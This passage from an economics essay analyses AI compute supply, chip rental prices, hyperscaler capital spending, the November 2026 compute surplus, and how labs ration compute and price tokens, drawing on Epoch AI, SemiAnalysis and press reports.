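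PJM then planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill the gap left by its July auction. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM (2026) now hopes to start the purchase on 1 March 2027. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 megawatts. If a company started planning a plant in July because of the shortage, that shortage could have shrunk by over 90 per cent by November.

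New plants also lower the price their owners receive for electricity. Crosier and colleagues modelled this with figures for Texas, starting from a price of $30 per megawatt-hour. They assumed that data centres add 6 gigawatts of demand a year and that other demand grows by 3 per cent a year. Under their formula, the price after six years would be about $50 if nobody built new plants, $35 if companies added 6 gigawatts a year, and $20 if they added 12. With 12 gigawatts a year, the industry would sell 36 per cent more electricity than with 6, but earn 23 per cent less from it. A large generating company therefore has a reason to build less even when it is confident about demand. A newcomer has no old plants whose earnings would fall, but it still has to borrow to build, even though other newcomers could push down the price.

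Long contracts can remove much of this risk. If an AI company agrees to pay for a power plant for 15 years, the plant's owner no longer has to guess how many chips TSMC will make. Golden and colleagues predict that on-site plants with guaranteed buyers would bring in the most new renewable capacity, because lenders charge less when income is certain. This prediction comes from theory, and they haven't tested it against data. Long contracts also determine who loses money if demand for AI falls short. Without them, Gallino warns, households could be paying for unused power infrastructure for decades.

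## What happened to the price and quantity of AI compute, 2023 to 2026

Companies added compute quickly from 2023 to 2026, despite full factories and long waits for power. If Dwarkesh Patel is right about supply, their fast-growing budgets should have raised the rent on a given amount of computing power. Rents rose steeply, but only from late 2025, and some fell sharply in November 2026.

### Chip sales

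Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI infers the number of chips of each type from company revenues, chip prices and analysts' reports. Nvidia publishes enough to make the estimates for its chips fairly reliable, but those for Amazon's Trainium chips rest on indirect evidence. For most entries, the true figure could be higher or lower by a factor of about 1.5.

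Adding up the entries in Epoch AI's quarterly table gives quantity and spending side by side.

| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Estimated spending on chips | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 million | $2.8 billion | $31,100 |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 million | $12.6 billion | $23,600 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 million | $28.9 billion | $21,300 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 million | $51.2 billion | $13,100 |

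The first two rows cover only Nvidia and Google, which sold more than 90 per cent of AI computing power at the time. The price of an H100-equivalent fell by 58 per cent in under three years, mostly because buyers moved to better chips. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, costs $37,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100, but does about 2.5 times as much computation, so each unit of computation is 41 per cent cheaper. Google's own chips also lower the average, because Epoch AI values them at what Google pays its suppliers, without Nvidia's margin.

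Epoch AI gives each chip model a single price, such as $25,000 for an H100 in every quarter, so these prices can't show whether sellers charged more during a shortage. In early 2026, when memory became expensive, sellers of complete servers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made chips harder to rent.

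AI chip sales kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents, about half of what the whole industry sold in the third quarter of 2025. Across all chipmakers, though, Epoch AI finds that growth has not accelerated beyond 2.5-fold a year and shows some signs of slowing. The slowdown is not statistically significant, and it may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

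### Chip rents

Most companies that rent chips sign contracts for six months or more and negotiate the price privately, so SemiAnalysis bases its index of H100 rents on a monthly survey. It asks more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers what they pay or charge under one-year contracts. It reports the middle half of the answers and checks them against completed deals, including a few it arranged itself. Its involvement in the market helps its accuracy but also gives it some interest in an active market.

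Advertised prices are easier to collect, but they are a worse guide. A cloud company that rents chips by the hour usually keeps its price unchanged for months. It raises the price when its chips are always busy and cuts it when too many sit idle, so the share of chips in use changes well before the price does. A simple average of advertised prices also gives a small seller as much weight as a large one. If one customer rents 900 chips at $2.50 an hour and ten others rent 10 chips each at $4, the average rent weighted by volume is $2.65, even though ten of the eleven customers pay $4.

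In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals from specialised cloud companies, weighted towards large deals, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median of 36 advertised prices was 29 per cent higher, at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | Chip | Type of price | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 1.70 |
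| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 |
| October 2026 | H100 | Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 |
| October 2026 | H100 | Advertised (EconoTimes) | 3.53 |
| November 2026 | H100 | Implied (EconoTimes) | 2.95 |

The rows come from different measures, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall trend is clear enough. H100 rents rose 38 per cent in five months, although until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips brought cheaper computing power to the market.

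SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to AI agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open models. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some companies renewed their H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

Blackwell rents rose faster, climbing 48 per cent in 60 days to $4.08 an hour in April (Tunguz, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, 2026). On 28 November the implied rental price was $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, a later Blackwell chip (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). An H200 cost $6.88, more than twice as much as an H100, though Epoch AI counts the two as equal in computing power. The H200's main advantage is its memory. Renters may have been paying for that memory, which suits AI agents, or the H200 figure may reflect only a few deals.

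The H100 came out in 2022, and its rental price rose while much better chips were arriving. This is what Patel's view predicts and some of the strongest evidence for it, but the rise lasted only about a year.

### What the largest buyers paid

In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, disclosed that Google would pay it $920 million a month for computing power until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The deal covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $11.50 per chip per hour.

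If the chips are Blackwells, Google agreed to pay more than twice the going rate. Blackwells rented for $4.08 in April and $9.52 in November, which suggests about $5 in early June if rents rose steadily and the two measures are comparable. The price also looks high relative to the power the chips use. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that ratio, Google's chips would need about 230 megawatts and cost about $48 million per megawatt a year. Dylan Patel put the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year.

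Some of that premium pays for speed, size and the right to leave early, rather than for scarcity. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google got a very large block of chips within four months and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If Google gave notice at the start of 2027, it would pay for about six months, or $5.5 billion, instead of $30 billion for the full term.

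SpaceX also had reason to want the deal because it was about to sell shares to the public and could show investors the revenue. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, considers three explanations for SpaceX's rentals and thinks all three probably apply: financial engineering, a real shortage and SpaceX's skill at building data centres. A high monthly fee is weaker evidence of scarcity when the customer can leave than when the contract is binding.

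Urgent buying of compute contributed to an operating loss at Anthropic. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. In its filing, Anthropic attributed its operating loss of $567 million that quarter mainly to expensive short-term contracts. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost only 13 per cent more than the same compute under long contracts, the extra cost was $575 million, enough to account for the whole loss. Anthropic said that the difference was significant, so the true premium was probably higher.

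Rental indices are therefore a poor guide to what a lab pays for extra compute. They mostly track ordinary rentals, and a lab that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place within months pays much more.

### Why these figures don't reveal the slope

We can't work out the slope of the supply curve from these prices and quantities, because demand and supply both moved. If a new model doubles what an hour of chip time can earn, rents jump before anyone has built another chip, and supply looks completely inelastic. If a new generation of chips ships in the same quarter as the model, rents might stay level while the quantity doubles, and supply looks perfectly elastic. Economists call this the identification problem.

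Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on chips rose 1.77-fold and computing power rose 2.86-fold. The spending figure looks reasonable, since large cloud companies' capital spending rose 1.73-fold between calendar years 2024 and 2025. These figures alone can't determine the supply elasticity (η), because any η in the spending rule fits them if the supply shift (B) is the right size.

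| Assumed elasticity (η) | Supply shift that fits the data | Growth in compute had spending stayed flat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 times | 2.86 times |
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 2.55 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 2.15 times |
| 4 | 19.6 times | 1.81 times |

The data fit η = 0 and η = 4 equally well. If η was 0, chipmakers would have delivered just as much computing power without the extra $22 billion a quarter, whereas if η was 4, the extra spending increased the computing power delivered by 58 per cent.

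Choosing between the rows requires an estimate of the supply shift that doesn't come from the same prices and quantities. One way to build it is to ask how much more compute chip designers got from the same wafers, memory and packaging, and how much more of these inputs factories would have supplied at unchanged prices. Call the first factor a and the second b. If chip companies' profit margins stayed the same, then

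η = ln(Q / (a·b)) / ln(a·P)

where Q is 2.86 and P, the change in the price of computing power, is 0.62. For b, the 1.2 that Dwarkesh Patel allows for new factories will do. If a is 1.8, η is 2.6. If a is 2, η is 0.8, and if a is 2.2, η is only 0.26. A modest disagreement about how fast chips improve covers the whole distance between an ordinary American factory and Patel's steep curve.

Patel's own figure for chip improvement, 1.4, doesn't fit any upward-sloping supply curve, because it implies that the price of the inputs fell by 13 per cent while chipmakers supplied twice as many of them. Either chips improved faster than he assumed or Epoch AI's fixed prices leave out a price increase.

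The surge in demand for AI agents in early 2026 is a better test of how supply responds to price, because it had little to do with the cost of making chips. H100 rents rose 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. With a supply elasticity of 4, chip sales would have more than tripled on top of their normal growth, and Epoch AI would have detected the increase. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have risen by an extra 18 per cent, which could easily fall within the margin of error. Supply within half a year was therefore much less elastic than 4, but the data can't distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from zero. Nvidia and TSMC had hardly raised their own prices by May, so little of the higher rent reached the companies that could have made more chips.

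### Capital spending and the money behind it

The largest cloud companies' capital spending rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, and should reach about $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI.

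Analysts' average forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). Computing power didn't grow any faster over those months, so buyers were spending about 50% more than expected for roughly the compute that earlier trends implied. A steep supply curve would produce this result. But some of the money went on land, buildings and equipment for sites that will open in 2027 or later, so nobody can yet say how much of the increase reflects higher prices.

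Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle can't keep raising their capital spending this quickly from their own earnings. Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending grew about 70 per cent a year from early 2023 to early 2026, while the cash their businesses generated grew about 23 per cent a year. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, or between the second and fourth quarters depending on when the trend starts. Epoch AI counts only cash payments, not new leases.

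The five companies' finances differ widely. Oracle already spends more than its operations bring in, while Microsoft will start to do so in 2028 on current trends. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operations generated 30 per cent more cash.

Lenders and shareholders have to fund the capital spending that operating cash flow doesn't cover. If operating cash flow matched capital spending at about $777 billion in 2026 and then grew by 23 per cent, it would reach about $956 billion in 2027. Vanguard's figures imply spending of about $1.1 trillion that year, which leaves a gap of around $145 billion. That gap looks manageable, since Alphabet alone has raised $85 billion by selling new shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If spending instead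 grew by another 70 per cent, the gap would be about $365 billion, more than four times what Alphabet raised. Few analysts expect this, and the forecasts behind the $1.1 trillion figure show spending staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

All five are profitable, and FactSet (2026) reports that they are turning to bonds, share sales and large leases. Smaller cloud companies have less room to raise money. They usually borrow against a signed contract, often for five years with an AI lab, and sometimes a cloud giant guarantees the payments. If labs ask for shorter terms or lower rents, these companies can borrow less and therefore build less.

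Labs depend on investors too. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trouble closing its latest funding round even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Tighter financing lowers demand for compute now and supply later, so it could lower rents in 2027 and cause a shortage in 2029.

### The surplus of November 2026

By late November, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rents. SpaceX cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. The new price was nearly 30 per cent lower but still 2.7 times the April market rate. Even after these falls, rents were far above their level before the year's rise.

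The surplus could mean that supply had begun to catch up with demand, but it is weak evidence that supply is elastic. A lot of compute arrived in the second half of 2026, but it was a scheduled delivery more than a response to high prices. Companies had ordered much of the equipment before rents took off, and computing power wasn't growing faster than its usual 2.5-fold a year. The deliveries included TPUs and the large Blackwell clusters that labs had ordered for themselves. SemiAnalysis had predicted in March that these clusters would decide whether labs kept competing for shorter contracts. Parekh reports that Anthropic has returned some rented chips, which fits its plan to replace expensive short-term compute.

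Some start-ups had also rented more than they needed. One broker said that a well-known AI company earning tens of millions of dollars a month had started reselling spare compute, McKay writes. Such reselling usually follows a shortage. In March, customers who rented chips by the hour refused to give them up even as prices rose, because they doubted they could get them back. Once rents stop rising, idle chips only cost money, and many holders try to get rid of them at the same time. This can create a surplus within weeks, even without any new chips.

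AI companies may also have less money to bid with. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic fought for customers and cheap open models improved. Customers used more AI, but their spending slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. If customers' spending stays flat, AI companies will eventually have to bid less for chips, however many tokens they sell.

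The coming change of chip generation explains why long contracts fell the most. Suppose a chip rents for $11 an hour today and Rubin chips will halve the cost of computing in a year. A customer who signs for three years expects the chip to be worth $11 in the first year and $5.50 in each of the next two, for an average of $7.33. That is a third below today's rent, close to the 30 to 40 per cent fall that The Information reported for multi-year contracts. A few months earlier, buyers who expected the shortage to last would have paid close to $11 for all three years. Their expectations for 2027 and 2028 may have changed in November.

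The pattern of prices supports this explanation. If demand for computing had collapsed, rents on old, inefficient chips should have dropped first. In the week to 28 November, the implied rent on the H100 rose 2.1 per cent, on the H200 14.7 per cent and on the B200 4.7 per cent. Only the rent on the B300, the newest of the four, fell, by 5.7 per cent. One week of implied prices is weak evidence, but other reports agree with it. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that start-ups that rent chips to run models for their customers were finding it harder to get enough capacity, and that some had begun to buy their own.

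The new export rules also give evidence about demand, because the 300 megawatts they freed shifted supply. That was only about 1 per cent of the capacity expected to come online in 2026. If it alone had caused the 10 per cent fall in rents that SemiAnalysis measured, a 10 per cent cut in rent would attract only 1 per cent more use. But most of the year's new capacity was already under contract. If only a tenth of it was on the market, the freed capacity added 10 per cent to the available supply, and demand was about as responsive to price as it is for an ordinary good. Either way, a small amount of capacity can move rents a lot when the rest is under contract.

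Most likely, buyers became less afraid of a long shortage, so they avoided expensive multi-year contracts and quickly resold compute they had hoarded, while compute for immediate use stayed fairly tight. Nervous investors and weaker customer spending probably added to this. The episode is evidence against Patel's forecast that buyers would keep bidding up long-term compute, but it is weak evidence of how many extra chips a high price brings. Stronger evidence that supply is catching up with demand would be H100 rents below their October 2025 low of $1.70 while total spending on compute was still rising, because supply would then be growing faster than spending.

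## Who gets scarce compute, and what users receive

Even in the tightest months of 2026, a lab with enough money could quickly get a large block of chips that another company already had. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute at its Colossus data centres, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. SpaceX's own AI developers had been using both sites, so the deal did not increase the world's supply.

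### Steep for the world, flat for one lab

The formula for the elasticity of wafer supply to AI companies also works for a single lab, if a is the lab's share of the world's compute and ε is how much everyone else cuts back when the price rises. Suppose the elasticity of world supply is 0.4, within the short-run range for AI chips, and ε is 0.5, which is a guess.

| Lab's share of world compute | Elasticity of supply to the lab | Lab's compute after it doubles its budget |
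|---|---|---|
| 12 per cent | 7.0 | 1.83 times |
| 20 per cent | 4.0 | 1.74 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 | 1.48 times |
| 80 per cent | 0.6 | 1.31 times |
| 100 per cent (the whole world) | 0.4 | 1.22 times |

A lab with 12 per cent of the world's compute gets 83 per cent more if it alone doubles its budget, but the world gets only 22 per cent more if every buyer does. On these figures, slightly more than half of the lab's extra compute comes from other users. The results are slightly too high for a lab that doubles its budget, because the supply curve it faces gets steeper as its share grows.

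OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world's total is less certain, because chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then but some weren't yet running. About 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. On these estimates of the total, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's compute.

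Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab. The middle estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51 per cent of the world's compute. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. The rest goes to smaller AI companies, systems that choose adverts and videos, and many other uses. A growing lab can outbid these users.

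### How long outbidding can last

In its simplest illustration, Epoch AI assumes that the two leading labs have 20 per cent of the world's compute and that their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's. Their share would then double in 2.5 years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Suppose those rates continue while the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do. The two labs' combined share of that stock then depends on how much compute each dollar buys. The table shows their share if the price of compute stays constant, and if a dollar buys 30 per cent more compute each year, which is about how fast chips have become more cost-effective in the past.

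| End of year | Constant price | 30 per cent more compute per dollar each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 2026 | 25 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 2027 | 35 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 2028 | 49 per cent | over 100 per cent |
| 2029 | 71 per cent | |

The labs run out of compute to take from other users during 2028 in one case and around 2030 in the other. Dylan Patel forecasts that they will hold about 70 per cent of compute in 2028, which falls between the two cases. If rents keep rising, a dollar buys less compute each year and the labs' share grows more slowly.

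Revenue lets OpenAI and Anthropic keep bidding for compute. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), although Anthropic counts some sales in full where OpenAI counts only its own share. Hutcheson also traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data-centre plans, much of it raised from investors before the company's revenue grew rapidly.

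But the bids are getting very large. In February OpenAI told investors that its planned compute would cost about $600 billion, and by July it had raised that to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It is on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). Anthropic has signed compute contracts that last for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a lab outbids everyone just before demand slows, it will have to keep paying for chips it can't use.

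Some compute also isn't for sale at any price a lab would pay. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Three of them supply most of Anthropic's compute and also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To reduce the risk, Anthropic has built software that moves its work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A lab that can use any chip has more sellers to choose from, so it faces a flatter supply curve than a lab tied to one design.

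Epoch AI calculates that once the two labs have most of the world's compute, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year for the labs' compute to grow fourfold a year.

### Customers or research

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40. OpenAI's split was about even that year, though it had spent a larger share on research in 2024.

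Like OpenAI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI compared each company's compute spending over a period with the cost of training the models it released one quarter later.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, half for customers and half for research. Its compute triples every year, so after three months it has grown 32 per cent, to 132 units. If customer demand has doubled by then, serving all of it takes 100 units and leaves 32 for research, 36 per cent less than before. If the lab keeps giving research half, customers get 66 units, about two-thirds of what they want. The lab could also raise prices, find a way to run its models with less compute, or rent compute from SpaceX.

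Research and customers compete for the same chips during the day, but less so at night. Customer demand peaks when people are awake, while experiments can run at any hour, so a lab with enough chips for the daytime peak can use some of them for research overnight.

Anthropic faced a more extreme version of this squeeze. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. If its gross margin was 80 per cent, inference cost $2.3 billion and $3.3 billion was left for research, more than three times the quarterly average for 2025. If the margin was 70 per cent, $2.1 billion was left. Research spending would have fallen to its 2025 level only if the margin was about 60 per cent. So the surge in customers probably didn't shrink Anthropic's research budget,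 although higher rents meant each dollar bought less compute than in 2025. Anthropic protected its research partly by limiting how much its customers could use.

### Usage limits instead of higher prices

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, such as OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, it had reduced how much Claude thinks by default before answering.

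Other companies made similar choices that spring. The Economist reported that OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, and moved the compute to more profitable uses, at a time when 4 million developers a week were using its coding assistant. On 20 April, Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions for its programming bot. Anthropic's service was down for an average of about 30 minutes a day that month.

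Some of these cases may have other explanations. Faulty software can cause outages, and OpenAI might have closed a costly video service anyway. Blocking outside tools also closed a loophole that gave subscribers far more than they paid for. But Anthropic's limits were tightest at the busiest hours and arrived in the quarter when its revenue rate more than tripled, as you would expect in a compute shortage.

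When compute ran short, the labs didn't raise prices as economists would expect, partly because most individual users pay a flat monthly fee. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, told Scientific American that someone who uses an AI model ten times as heavily costs its provider roughly ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of email costs hardly more than a light one. A subscriber who has paid $20 pays nothing extra for the next question, so only a limit will stop them from asking it. Heim also thought that labs would rather let everyone use the product a little than charge prices that drive many people away. Anthropic also had reason not to raise prices because OpenAI's coding assistant offered more usage for the money.

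Lowering a plan's usage limit raises the price per token even if the plan's listed price stays the same. If a $20 plan allows 10 million tokens a month, a subscriber who uses the full allowance pays $2 per million tokens. If the lab cuts the allowance to 5 million, that subscriber pays $4 per million. Subscribers also get less for the same money when the model thinks for less time. List prices therefore understate scarcity in AI, as they do in industries where manufacturers at full capacity turn customers away.

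Usage limits also have a drawback because they ignore how much each person values access. A cap takes the same hour from a programmer who would pay $50 for it as from a hobbyist who would pay 50 cents. The labs have partly fixed this by selling expensive plans, such as ChatGPT's $200 tier, and by charging businesses per token through an API. Customers can then pay more for more usage while the $20 plan stays at the same price.

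### What tokens cost

API prices are the easiest to compare. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI charged about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, while Moonshot charged $4 for its open model Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher on the combined Epoch Capabilities Index. A programmer with $300 could pay for prompts and get about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi.

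For several years, listed prices mostly fell as models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost half as much as Claude 2. Chip rents rose for most of 2026, but Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter and token prices fell across the industry. Epoch AI had expected scarcity to push up the price of tokens from large models while everyday users moved to smaller ones, but that didn't happen in the second half of the year.

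Token prices and compute rents can move in opposite directions because the labs' margins are so large. If inference costs a lab $1 and its gross margin is 80 per cent, it charges $5. If competition then cuts the margin to 70 per cent while compute gets 20 per cent more expensive, inference costs $1.20 and the lab charges $4. Customers get a 20 per cent price cut during a shortage. This can't go on indefinitely, because once margins are thin, higher compute costs have to raise token prices.

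### Why dear compute favours the best model

Through the Alchian–Allen effect, more expensive compute can make the best model cheaper relative to a rival, but only if markup makes up a larger share of the best model's price than of the rival's. GPT-5.5 and Kimi probably meet that condition. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earned a 50 per cent gross margin on GPT-5.5 and that Moonshot sold Kimi's tokens close to cost. On those guesses, about $15 of GPT-5.5's $30 price was compute and $15 was markup, while nearly all of Kimi's $4 price was compute. If compute became three times as expensive and OpenAI kept its $15 markup, GPT-5.5 would cost $60 and Kimi $12. GPT-5.5 would still cost 5 times as much as Kimi, down from 7.5 times.

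The gap matters much less when the weaker model needs more tokens to finish the same job, for example because it makes mistakes and has to retry. The table compares the cost of a job that takes GPT-5.5 a million output tokens.

| Kimi's tokens per GPT-5.5 token | Kimi and GPT-5.5 in May 2026 | With compute three times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 and $30 | $12 and $60 |
| 3 | $12 and $30 | $36 and $60 |
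| 5 | $20 and $30 | $60 and $60 |

If Kimi needs five times as many tokens, it is a third cheaper at May 2026 prices and no cheaper once compute triples in price. It also takes longer and leaves the user more to check. In a severe shortage, the best model could easily be the cheaper choice for a hard programming job. Both models summarise an email correctly the first time, so Kimi stays far cheaper for that task.

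The example assumes that OpenAI keeps its markup at $15, but OpenAI could raise the markup as its rival's price advantage disappeared. The benefit of the effect would then go to OpenAI instead of its users.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic earned more than half of the revenue in a generative AI market of nearly $200 billion a year, while no other company that mainly develops models was known to earn as much as $1 billion. Customers clearly pay a lot for the best models. But the price cuts later in the year came partly because cheap open models had improved, and the heaviest users slowed their spending the most. If expensive compute had been the main influence on their choices, they should have been the last to cut back.

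### Who goes without

Ordinary chatbot users are the least likely to lose access because their answers cost little to produce. A rack of 72 GB200 chips would cost $685 an hour at the November rent of $9.52 an hour for a similar chip. If the rack generates 400,000 tokens a second, as Epoch AI estimated for short prompts, a 1,000-token answer costs about a twentieth of a cent. Real costs are higher because racks don't run at full capacity all day, but even if rents rose tenfold, a few adverts could probably cover the cost of a free chatbot.

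Long tasks are much more exposed to higher chip rents. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same chips produce about 40 times fewer tokens, so an answer costs around 2 cents. An AI agent that takes 200 such steps costs about $4, or less if it can reuse what it has already read. At triple the rent, it would cost about $11. A company would pay that to fix a software fault, but a hobbyist might not. Video generators like Sora are also exposed, because they use a lot of compute to make clips that most viewers wouldn't pay for.

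Academic researchers who train models are in a worse position than people who only use them. Congress approved $30 million to run the National AI Research Resource, which gives American scientists access to compute, through the 2026 fiscal year. CNAS compares this with about $690 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies, roughly $23,000 for every public dollar. At the October rent of $2.74 an hour, $30 million would rent 1,250 H100s for a year if it all went on chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Running at a third of full speed, the 1,250 chips would do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in the year, shared among all the scientists in the programme. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10^26 operations, about eight times that total.

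A cheaper model can't make up for this. A biologist who wants help with a protein can use Kimi, but a computer scientist studying how a training method behaves at large scale has to train a large model. Work that needs a lot of compute therefore moves into the labs, which may not publish it.

People who can't afford the best models still get better ones every year, because cheaper models offer roughly what the best ones did a few months earlier. The most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, and the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Another comparison suggests a longer gap. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in May 2026, scored about as well as GPT-5 had the previous August.

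Users who are priced out rely on cheap open models, whose developers also need compute, and many of those developers are Chinese. In March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity for those chips to its Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. CNAS wants the US government to keep scarce chips away from China for security reasons. If Chinese developers fall behind as a result, the cheap models that priced-out users in other countries rely on will fall behind too.

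## What this means for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters of AI capability often start from planned spending, because labs and cloud companies announce it years ahead. They convert the spending into compute, multiply that by the gains they expect from better algorithms, and use the scores of past models to estimate capability from the result. Converting spending into compute requires a price, and when the supply curve is steep, that price rises with total spending.

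### Where forecasts assume a price

The crudest forecast divides future spending by today's price, and it can be too high or too low. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, this method would have predicted a 1.77-fold rise in the computing power sold. The actual rise was 2.86-fold, because supply expanded faster than spending.

Dividing spending by a fixed price overestimates compute when spending grows faster than supply. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold early in 2026. If compute budgets had kept pace with revenue, this method would have predicted an 8-fold annual increase in compute, but sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year.

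Many forecasts extrapolate a trend in price instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that the computation a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes it will grow 1.4-fold a year. This is better than assuming a fixed price, but in the spending rule the price depends on the ratio of spending to the supply shift (B), so the trend continues only if that ratio keeps changing as it did in the past. A dollar buys less compute than the trend implies if spending speeds up, and more if spending levels off.

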